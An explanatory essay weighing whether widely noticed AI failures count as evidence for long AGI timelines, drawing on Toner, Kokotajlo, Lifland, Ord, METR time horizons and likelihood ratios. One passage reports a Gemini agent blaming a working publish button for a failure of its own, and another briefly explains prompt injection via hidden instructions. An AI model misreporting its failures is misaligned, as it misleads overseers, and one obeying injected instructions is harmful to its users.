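# Embarrassing AI failures as evidence about AI timelines

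## What does it mean for an AI failure to favour long timelines?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some high level of ability, usually the ability to do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Forecasters use evidence such as test scores, the revenue of AI companies and surveys of researchers. Embarrassing failures, which are widely noticed failures by capable AI systems at tasks that seem easy for people, are a more informal kind of evidence. Some observers conclude from them that human-level AI must be decades away. Others agree that the failures happened but reject that conclusion, because they think anyone who expected human-level AI within a few years should have expected failures like these on the way.

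Two tests of the leading models of mid-2024 show how odd the failures can be. The first, GPQA, is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare systems. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions so that a search engine would be of little help. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who hold or are working towards a PhD in the relevant field get 65% of them right, while skilled people from other fields get 34%, even after an average of more than half an hour with unrestricted web access. On the hardest 198 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 53.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*. Guessing would yield 25%. For the second test, in *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) showed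 the same two models simple drawings of two bent lines and asked whether the lines crossed twice, once or not at all. GPT-4o was right 41.6% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75.4%. Guessing would give 33%, and the researchers expected people to score 100%. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, compares the two results in her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. She supposes that her three-year-old could probably do the line task within a year but would still be nowhere close to answering the science questions.

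Newer models have long since replaced both of these, but they show the same pattern. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July, Rob Wiblin (2026) reports that an OpenAI model had refuted a well-known conjecture in geometry that May. In the same months, AIs managing a real shop and a real café were steadily running down their bank balances.

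*Jaggedness* means being expert at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder. The word comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, and colleagues. The study tested 758 knowledge workers on realistic consulting tasks developed with the Boston Consulting Group. It used "jagged technology frontier" to describe how help from AI improves people's work on some tasks and worsens it on others that seem similarly difficult. In *The Shape of AI*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick applies the word to the abilities of the AI itself, which is now the usual sense. Toner lists several likely causes of jaggedness, such as how easily a computer can check whether an answer is right.

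Jaggedness matters for forecasting because we cannot judge a jagged system's other abilities from its performance on one task, as we can fairly well with people. A teacher who watches a pupil fail at long division can assume that the pupil would also fail at calculus. But a model that fails at counting crossings may still be strong at physics, and a good physics score does not show that it could run a shop.

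### Short and long timelines

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. The *short-timeline view* is that AGI will probably arrive within a few years, and the *long-timeline view* is that it is probably more than a decade away. Plenty of people hold neither view, since there is a gap between "a few years" and "a decade". The labels have also shifted, and many timelines now called long would once have been called short. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years, while people with "long" ones saw no sign of AGI within 30.

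Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are among the best-documented forecasters with short timelines. Both belong to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* depicted a very fast path to powerful AI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their median dates for the Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thinks this is as likely as not to have happened, was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. The group sets a higher bar for AGI, which it defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2030. Lifland expects even the coding milestone later than Kokotajlo does, which makes him one of the more cautious forecasters with short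 timelines.

By August, the forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had moved slightly earlier again. Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The update also states clearly an assumption that the earlier forecasts had left vague, that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible and no government steps in to slow it. Such a forecast could be right about what is technically feasible and still give too early a date if a government does slow progress.

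On the long side, Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Ord's own median is 2038 for "transformative AI", by which he means AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He would object to being put on either side, because the point of his essay is that people should hold broad timelines, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. But his median is twelve years off, which is just far enough to count as long.

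Part of the gap between 2030 and 2045 therefore comes from forecasters defining the milestone differently. Kokotajlo's date is for a level of ability, which a system could reach in a laboratory before anyone had used it much. Erdil's is for the automation of a whole class of work, and Ord's is for an effect on the world. An embarrassing failure may not be equally strong evidence about all three. A model that manages a shop badly is plainly some way from automating remote work, but it is much less obvious that it is also far from speeding up research.

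Forecasters still disagree when they all answer the same question. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians were far apart. But their distributions overlapped a good deal, and since then Kokotajlo's has shifted later and Erdil's earlier. Even Kokotajlo's recent forecast for AGI has an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Forecasts this wide are hard to refute with a single failure, which can at most move some probability from earlier years to later ones.

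### Two readings of the same failures

The best-known cases come from video games, businesses and puzzles. In the games and businesses, the AI model works as an *agent*, meaning that it chooses actions and sees their results in a loop, without a person directing each step. It acts through a *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a view of its task. The harness makes it harder to tell what caused a failure. Toner describes a Gemini model that had to sell merchandise online in the AI Village, a project that gives AI models a computer and a goal. Gemini complained in a blog post of technical bugs, including an unresponsive "publish" button. An editor's note explained that the button worked and that Gemini had been unable to click on it properly. Someone who saw only the score would have a hard time telling whether Gemini was bad at business or bad at clicking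 buttons.

People who take such failures as a sign of long timelines think that exam results are misleading. Models excel at clear, structured tasks whose answers a computer can check, because developers can train them on huge numbers of attempts with quick feedback. Most jobs are messier. A manager has to work out what deserves attention, deal with odd problems as they come up, and wait months to learn whether a decision was good, if it ever becomes clear. Wiblin regards this as the strongest case against early AGI, since models perform much worse on messy work and are probably improving more slowly at it too. Mollick adds that current models do not permanently learn from the tasks they do, that fixing this may be harder than researchers expect, and that AI could become superhuman in many fields without ever quite covering everything people do. On this view, a shop that goes broke under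 AI management is evidence that models lack some general ability that nearly every job requires. Raising exam scores will not produce that ability, so AGI has to wait for a discovery whose date nobody can predict.

The rival reading starts from the point that, until AGI arrives, there will by definition be some things that people can do and AI can't. Because AI abilities are jagged, some of those things will look absurdly easy, and AI may keep failing at them until shortly before AGI. Mollick describes a drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which human ability stays fixed while the frontier of AI ability expands, until AI exceeds human ability even in its weakest areas. Mollick doubts that it will be so simple, but he explains how AI could catch up suddenly. Historians of technology use the term "reverse salient" for the one lagging component that holds back an entire system. AI companies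 concentrate their effort on such components, and when they fix one, the whole system can improve abruptly. Mathematics, for example, was a notorious weakness of AI until recently. Toner, who expects jaggedness to last, insists that it is compatible with AI being very disruptive in the short run. On this reading, failures such as a lost game or a bankrupt shop are evidence about the order in which AI gains abilities, but only weak evidence about when it will gain the last of them.

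### The likelihood ratio

Both readings explain the failures, so explaining them cannot be the test. Wiblin touches on the right one when he turns from the year's evidence to what it should do to a forecast. That depends, he says, on what the forecaster was predicting in the first place. Probability theory makes the thought exact by means of the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable an observation is if one view is true, divided by how probable it is if the other is true. To learn what an observation should do to one's opinion, one multiplies:

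posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds say how much more probable one view seemed than the other before the observation, and the posterior odds say the same for afterwards. If L stands for the long-timeline view, S for the short-timeline view and F for a failure, then

P(L | F) / P(S | F) = [P(L) / P(S)] × [P(F | L) / P(F | S)]

where P(L | F) means the probability of L once F has occurred. This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. The ordinary form of the rule gives P(L | F) as P(F | L) × P(L) / P(F), and likewise for S. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(F), which is convenient, since nobody knows how probable the failure was all things considered.

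Suppose a woman wakes to a wet street in a dry month. Either it rained in the night or the street-cleaning lorry came past, and from the season alone she would put the odds of rain against the lorry at 1 to 3. Either would certainly have wetted the street, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 3. Then she sees that the roofs are wet too. Suppose roofs are still wet in the morning after 90% of rainy nights, and wet with dew after 5% of dry ones. The likelihood ratio is 90 to 5, or 18, so the odds become 18 to 3 and the probability of rain rises to about 86%. The wet roofs are *diagnostic*, meaning that their likelihood ratio is far enough from 1 to help tell the two explanations apart.

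An AI failure can fit the long-timeline view perfectly and still be no evidence for it, if it fits the short-timeline view equally well. In the same way, rain fully explained the wet street, but the wet street was no evidence of rain. This mistake is easy to make. Someone who believes that AI lacks something fundamental sees a model wander in circles through a children's game, and is right that the belief predicts this. But they also need to estimate how likely the failure would be if timelines were short. That means imagining in some detail a world in which AGI arrives in 2030, and asking how often the models of a few years earlier would wander in circles there. If those models would do so about as often, the failure doesn't change the odds.

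Impressive results, too, should change a forecast only if they were unexpected. In his review of 2026, Wiblin is impressed that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four months, but he had expected this, so it didn't change his forecast. AI's poor performance on messy real-world work was the only item on his list that pushed his forecast later, and a forecaster who had expected the shops to do badly would have had no reason to make that change. Five other items pushed Wiblin's forecast earlier, and on balance his timeline shortened by about a year.

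People on both sides tend to forget that an AI's failure at a task can be evidence for long timelines only if success would be evidence for short ones. On each view, the probabilities of failure and success add up to 1, so if failure is more probable on the long view than on the short, success must be more probable on the short view than on the long. Wiblin accepts this. If AI-run shops began to turn a profit and compete with human managers, he would take it as a very strong sign that AGI was close.

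The formula does not supply the probabilities, and a predicted date for AGI does not by itself imply how well AI will run shops or play video games before then. Two people who both expect AGI in 2030 may disagree about what AI will be bad at in the meantime. If one expects weaknesses to disappear gradually and together, while the other expects some to last almost until AGI arrives, the bankruptcy of an AI-run shop would count against the first view but not the second. P(F | S) therefore has to come from what people with short timelines believe about the path to AGI, and the most trustworthy guide to those beliefs is what they wrote before the failures occurred.

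## What failures did short-timeline forecasters predict?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed short-timeline forecast. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI surpasses all humans at all tasks by the end of 2027. But its chapter on mid-2025 is titled "Stumbling Agents" and describes agents that are impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. Social media is full of stories about tasks "bungled in some particularly hilarious way". Advertisements show the agents ordering burritos and adding up a month's expenses, but the agents struggle to find users.

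The chapter on early 2026 is more specific. By then OpenBrain has released Agent-1, which has more factual knowledge than any human and solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly. But it does badly even at simple long-horizon tasks, such as "beating video games it hasn't played before". These tasks take many steps, so an agent has to keep track of its progress and recover from its mistakes. In a margin note, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that the same model would match a top professional team on hacking problems that take the team four hours. So they predicted a model with very uneven abilities less than two years before superhuman AI. The passage doesn't mention running a shop, which is also a long-horizon task.

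### How much credit the prediction deserves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, the AI Futures Project forecasters called their own passage on unreliable agents "broadly accurate", adding only that coding agents had perhaps been slightly more reliable than they expected.

*Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, a July 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, had objected to this sort of marking. An online tracker was then giving the scenario a score of 100%, but the post argued that the statements counted as correct were obvious, very general or already true when the scenario was published. The line about video games may also have described the present rather than predicted anything, because by April 2025 Anthropic's Claude had already spent more than a month getting stuck in Pokémon on a public stream.

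Eli Lifland's account in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about the making of the scenario, offers a partial defence. He recalls that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, and says Kokotajlo already thought then that AI was very good at most things other than long-horizon agency, and that this was the main thing left to train. If he is right, the belief behind the passage is a year older than the Pokémon stream. But Lifland was speaking two years later, and he also says that a lot of the draft changed. He doesn't say whether the bungled tasks or the video games were in the first draft.

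The passage is vague and shows little foresight. Millions of people were about to try AI agents, and some of the results were bound to be funny, so even someone who expected AGI in 2060 could have agreed with it. The passage doesn't need to show foresight, though, because a failure that both sides expected doesn't favour either of them.

The vague wording leaves open how bad the failures were supposed to be. An agent bungles its task whether it orders the wrong burrito or bankrupts a business. A failure much worse than the forecasters had in mind would still count against them, but we can't tell from the wording how bad it would have to be. The wording may not be the forecasters' own. According to the online edition of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging, and "the fun parts of the story are his".

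The passage comes with two precise forecasts, and both were too high. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from software projects, but the best score was 74.5%. They also predicted 65% on OSWorld, which tests basic computer tasks such as updating a spreadsheet. The best agent scored 38% when they were writing, and a typical skilled person scores about 70%. In mid-July the best score was 45.2%, according to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*. One of the scenario's co-authors replied to the post that he had meant the end of August, but he doubted that the extra weeks would make much difference.

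The size of the first miss depends on the starting score. The AI Futures Project puts the best score at publication at 72%, in which case agents made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The LessWrong post starts from 65%, a figure from the public leaderboard, which makes it nearly half. SWE-bench Verified has also turned out to be a poor measure. The Decoder, in "OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on", reported on an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Faulty tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, so it is hard to say what a fair test would have shown.

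Still, these misses are better evidence about timelines than the stories of bungled tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks than people who expected it later. Slow gains are therefore less likely if the short view is right than if the long one is, which makes them evidence for longer timelines. The co-author who replied on LessWrong agreed that the scores should move timelines slightly later, but he thought there were too few early data points to conclude that the scenario's dates were unlikely.

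The AI Futures Project estimated that, across all the quantitative predictions for 2025, events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It averaged within categories first, because seven of its fifteen predictions were about computing power. A plain average would have given 75%. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, but by then it had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts from the calculation, so the two figures are not comparable. It also conceded that the scenario was clearly wrong about politics. The scenario has China merging its AI companies' research by the middle of 2026, and nothing like that seems to have happened.

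### A scenario from 2021

*What 2026 looks like* (2021) avoids the problem of hindsight, because Kokotajlo wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT. It was the opening of a future history that he meant to continue until "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc", and it predicts many weaknesses in AI. In his 2023, AI is enormously hyped, but most of the new apps "don't actually work yet". In his 2024, the models write notes to themselves as they work, but they easily get "distracted", go off in a silly direction and end up producing gibberish. They can do some impressive things, but for most tasks nobody can get them to do even an acceptable job every time, because they "just make dumb mistakes".

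This is better evidence than the passage in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo could not have copied these failures from the news, because the agents that would commit them did not exist yet. He also expected the failures to occur on the way to a transformed world, so he thought dumb mistakes were compatible with rapid progress.

Kokotajlo was wrong about video games, though. In his chapter for 2026, people download AI companions that play games with them and learn new ones every month. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he admits that he missed "the whole video game connection". He had assumed that companies would build agents by training language models on games, beginning with the strategy game Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. He now thinks that games were a poor investment, because a model needs a lot of expensive computation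 to process moving images, and a chatbot that plays Minecraft would bring in little extra revenue.

His explanation is plausible, and if it is right, failure at games reflects what companies chose to pay for. But he gave it after the fact. In 2021 Kokotajlo expected AI to be good at games by 2026, and in 2025 he and his colleagues expected it to be bad at them. The two forecasts do not quite contradict each other, because the AI companions in the 2021 forecast train on the games they play, while Agent-1 plays games it has not seen before. Even so, Kokotajlo seems to have changed his mind much less about whether agents would be clumsy than about what they would be clumsy at.

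### Forecasts that leave less room for failure

Other people with short timelines have described smoother progress. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a chart on which AI rises from the level of a preschooler to that of a schoolchild and eventually an AI researcher. The chart is a simplification, but anyone who took its levels literally would expect a model at the high-school level to do what a ten-year-old can do, including finishing a children's video game.

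Anthropic made a bolder forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House's science policy office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt examines this forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Anthropic describes powerful AI as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and working by itself for days or weeks on anything a person can do through a computer. In an essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives ordering materials and giving directions to humans as examples, and says the AI would be more skilled than the most capable people in the world.

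An AI like that could presumably run a shop. If the best models of mid-2026 lose money running one, they would have to improve a great deal within a few months for Anthropic to be right, while a forecaster whose median is 2030 allows several more years for that improvement. The same failure can therefore be strong evidence against Anthropic's timeline but almost no evidence against the 2030 forecast.

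Anthropic published few intermediate forecasts, so it is hard to establish how much failure it expected along the way. Greenblatt tried to reconstruct what it expected. In his version, by September 2026 AI usually completes engineering tasks that would take a person many months, but its abilities still have "holes" that make it unreliable even on some small tasks. Faster research then fills the holes by December. Greenblatt built this version by compressing the events of *AI 2027* into 60% of the time, so the holes may reflect Kokotajlo's expectations more than Anthropic's. That would make them weaker evidence that even the boldest forecasters allowed for embarrassing failures. Greenblatt gave the company's forecast a probability of about 6%, though he thought AI of this kind was more likely than not within ten years.

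### The route through AI research

Kokotajlo and Lifland can take lost games and failed shops calmly because of how they expect AGI to arrive. They expect AI to automate coding at an AI company first, then the rest of AI research, including choosing experiments. The company would then improve its AI faster, the better AI would do better research, and after some months or a few years of this the company would reach AGI.

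Coding comes first, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, because AI companies concentrate on it and own large amounts of code to train on, and because a computer can easily check whether a program works. The AI also doesn't have to be reliable over long periods to be useful, since a manager can divide a day's programming into small pieces. The scenario compares Agent-1 to a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". By early 2026 in the scenario, AI has made OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster, so the company does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half.

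No step in this sequence requires an AI that can sell snacks or find its way out of a cave. A model could still be bad at both when it automates AI research, and its successors could then acquire the missing skills quickly. In Greenblatt's reconstruction, AI still lags in other fields when it takes over AI research, but the faster research soon reduces how much data a model needs to become good at something new.

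This argument does not apply to every failure. Lifland told AXRP that the main parts of long-horizon agency include noticing and correcting mistakes, breaking down a problem, telling whether one is making progress, and switching to a different approach. A software engineer needs all of these. If an agent spends days in the same corridor of a game because it never notices that its plan has failed, it lacks a skill that Lifland considers necessary, and his forecast should move a little. The failure is little evidence about when AI will automate coding if the agent is stuck only because it cannot make out the door in the image.

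Lifland says he is very uncertain how strong the feedback will be, since each software improvement may be harder to find than the last. Greenblatt argues that AI can speed up engineers quite a bit before overall progress changes much, and that the large acceleration comes only when AI is more capable. This is partly because researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which need scarce computing power however quickly someone writes the code. If the feedback is weak, AI will have to learn to run shops without much of a speedup, and a bad performance in 2026 will be more relevant to when AGI arrives.

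### What moved the forecasts

The indicators that the AI Futures Project follows fit this route. The best known is the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures or estimates how long a human expert takes to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take people less than a minute, and they fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon, and a stricter version uses 80%.

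In late 2025 Greenblatt extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026. Progress was faster than this projection. METR's "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview by May 2026, and METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

Turning a time horizon into a date for automated coding also requires judging how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs and whether the horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate. Lifland told AXRP that he puts 90% on each doubling taking less additional input than the one before, with input combining computing power and better algorithms. He reasons that an AI which beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. He also finds it intuitive that going from one-minute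 tasks to five-minute tasks takes many new skills, while going from a hundred-year project to a five-hundred-year one takes few. He admits that he can't state this intuition rigorously and that the shape of the curve is very hard to set.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had come to prefer *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all, so the group looks at uplift minus 1 and, in its simplest model, assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. The waiting time for an Automated Coder is then

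t = d × log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

where U₀ is the uplift today, U₁ is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for U₀, 20 for U₁ and five months for d. The fraction comes to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings, so the wait is about 21 months and ends in spring 2028.

The result is sensitive to today's uplift, which nobody knows well. Staff at Anthropic reported an uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If today's uplift is 1.2 instead of 2, the wait grows to about 33 months. The group's third indicator is the leading AI company's revenue, which it uses as a rough measure of how useful AI is to paying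 customers. All three indicators give similar dates for the Automated Coder, though the same few people chose the inputs for each.

These forecasters have moved their timelines both earlier and later, and newspapers have sometimes misreported the changes. When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. Several newspapers then compared that most likely year with newer medians and so exaggerated the shift, as the group complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The forecasts did lengthen during 2025, and by the end of the year Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The evidence the forecasters discussed in that period included the disappointing score on SWE-bench Verified, a lower estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research,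 and a randomised trial by METR in which open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools.

By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons. New models had kept up the fast trend in time horizons, and both forecasters now thought the horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The coding agent Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies, whose judgement the group respects, also still predicted automated AI research even sooner.

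None of these reasons involves games or shops. That is consistent, since the route the forecasters predict doesn't depend on either, but it leaves them open to a fair criticism. Time horizons and coding uplift both measure AI on the kind of work it does best. If messy work like shopkeeping turns out to hold up AI research too, these two indicators could keep looking good for a long time before they reflected the problem. Revenue is a better safeguard, because customers will eventually stop paying for agents that can't do their jobs, but it too can grow for years from coding alone.

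## Why can AI be expert at hard tasks and fail easy ones?

AI is good at coding and mathematics partly because of how developers train it. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which gives it broad knowledge. Developers then make it practise tasks and reward the attempts that succeed, a method called *reinforcement learning*. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that the model must be able to restart the task, make many attempts and get a reward for the good ones (quoted in Willison, 2025). A programming exercise meets these requirements because a computer can mark it. In a review of 2025, Karpathy wrote that training on automatically checkable answers had become a major new stage that year, and that models had learned from it to break problems into intermediate steps (quoted in Willison, 2025).

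Planning a child's summer takes no great intellect, but a computer can't easily grade the plan. In Toner's example, a parent has to choose among camps of different lengths and quality, some of which the child's friends are attending, and perhaps do the same for two more children. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

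Some tasks depend on information that nobody can easily give the model. A model works from its *context window*, the material it can take in at one time. A programmer can paste a whole program into it. Toner contrasts this with a colleague's job managing grants at Georgetown. The colleague has to use several awkward web portals, follow guidance that is partly out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception and how to stay on good terms with them. Even a small gap like this can mean a person is still needed. Mollick describes in One Useful Thing how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical evidence, in two days. The researchers estimated that the same work would take people about 12 work-years. But the AI couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors,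 but a person still had to deal with them.

AI models are also weak at spelling because they don't receive text as individual letters. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with a number. In 2024 chatbots were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The question is a bit like showing someone the numeral 17 and asking how many n's it contains. The numeral doesn't show the letters, so they have to remember the spelling of "seventeen" and count.

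Models also reason better about words than about pictures. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) discusses results on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that involves finding the shape that completes a pattern. Models did worse than most people when given the images, but when given descriptions in words, the top models gained 15 to 40 points and beat most people. That suggests a failure of perception more than of reasoning, although whoever writes the description has already solved part of the problem by choosing which features to mention. Perception is also improving. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, while people average 88.9%.

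Memory has improved much less. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) assessed GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities drawn from a standard theory of human intelligence. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Anything such a model needs to remember must fit in its context window or in notes that the harness saves and shows it later. It is like an employee who starts each day remembering nothing about the job and has only a notebook to go by. The notebook may record that a supplier was late, but it's a poor substitute for months of practice. Hendrycks and colleagues add that very long inputs are expensive and can't replace memory when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

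Finally, some AIs face people who want them to fail. Toner points out that customers and hackers may try to trick an AI that deals with the public, whereas nobody is trying to trick one that scientists use for their own research. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that a model reading it will obey them. A human assistant would usually ignore a stranger's email that said to forward all the company's invoices. Attackers look for the one trick that works, so high average performance gives little protection.

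These weaknesses don't matter equally for a forecast. Few jobs involve counting letters, but nearly all of them involve remembering what happened last week.

### Moravec's paradox

Such failures are surprising partly because people misjudge which tasks are easy. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could perform very well at some tasks that people find difficult while struggling with apparently basic ones. According to *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), he found that high-level reasoning took little computation compared with low-level perception. This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

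Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, moving and navigating for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made human brains extremely good at all three. We do these things without noticing any effort, so we call them easy. Formal mathematics is only a few thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have adapted us to it, so it feels hard even when it takes few steps. A very difficult task may therefore feel easy because evolution has made us good at it.

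Recent measurements fit this explanation only in part. Infants acquire *object permanence*, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) lists this understanding among the weakest abilities of the AI systems it covers, along with planning actions. General knowledge and language are among the strongest, but so is social cognition, which evolved over a very long time. The enormous amount people have written about one another probably makes up for the missing evolutionary history.

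### Toner's case that jaggedness will last

Toner expects difficulties with checking, context, adversaries and physical work to keep AI uneven for a long time. Many jobs that look purely mental have a physical side. An event planner can do most of the work on a screen, but does it better after walking through the venue. Toner's husband, a chemist, used to work in Germany with a senior scientist who could in principle have advised him by video call. That advice would count as cognitive work if the term means anything a person can do remotely, but it would draw on 40 or 50 years of handling equipment. Toner has a hard time imagining an AI giving it well without that experience.

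Toner describes two common reasons for expecting jaggedness to disappear. One is that AI companies will soon offer a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do everything a remote employee does. The other is that AI will automate AI research and then remove its own remaining weaknesses. Toner says people who expect this might be right, but she objects that they consider only the end result. She compares them to someone who watches hot and cold fluid mix and cares only that the temperature will eventually be even. Before then, the fluid forms intense hot and cold swirls, and any given part of it may spend a long time in one. She would rather ask in what order AI acquires its abilities, how far apart they arrive, and how intensively people can use each one.

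Toner says explicitly that AI could stay jagged while progress is fast and disruptive, and that it could even become better than people at most or all things in the long run. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that highly uneven systems could transform society long before they are highly skilled at everything. Toner's argument is therefore not a reason to expect an uneventful decade. It does bear on AGI, because AGI requires nearly all cognitive work, so a few persistent weaknesses could delay it while AI was already changing much else.

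Her case is stronger for some weaknesses than for others. Researchers can work on poor vision at a computer, so automated research might fix it quickly. It is less likely to teach an AI how to get an exception out of a university's finance office, because the relevant facts are not on any computer and differ from one university to the next.

### Measuring jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to put a number on jaggedness. One first chooses a list of tasks. They may be cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the jobs for which people actually use AI. For each task, one then compares the model with people:

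z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the model's score, μ is the average human score, and σ is the standard deviation of the human scores, a measure of how much people differ. A z of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the average person. To stop a few vastly superhuman scores from swamping the rest, Morris and colleagues cut z off at a limit in both directions, for example at 3 and −3. The resulting set of values is the model's *jaggedness profile*, and its spread is the *jaggedness index*, J:

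J = √[(1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²]

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the z values. J is zero if the model is equally far above or below people at everything, so a uniformly terrible model counts as perfectly smooth. People's own abilities are uneven too, but because the method uses human scores as its baseline, a model with the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses is smooth by definition.

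The paper works through one example, with a mathematics competition (AIME 2025, marked out of 15) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| | Mathematics | z | Visual puzzles | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 0 | 64.2% | 0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

On these two tests the newer model is both better and smoother. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method, and there are good reasons not to draw broader conclusions from them. The mathematics baseline comes from strong students, so the model would score much further above a baseline drawn from the general public. The tests also have a maximum score. A model with full marks on both would have z values of about 2.50 and 1.57 and a J of about 0.47, so the index has to fall as models approach full marks,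 regardless of their other abilities. The result also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the same puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's "Claude Opus 5", so a list containing only these two tests would no longer show any weakness.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later proposal from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends testing AI systems on ten mental faculties and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. It illustrates the method with hypothetical systems and reports no measurements. Hendrycks and colleagues score real models on ten abilities worth 10% each, and give GPT-4 a total of 27% and GPT-5 a total of 57%. They warn that a total can mislead, since a model with no long-term memory could still reach 90%.

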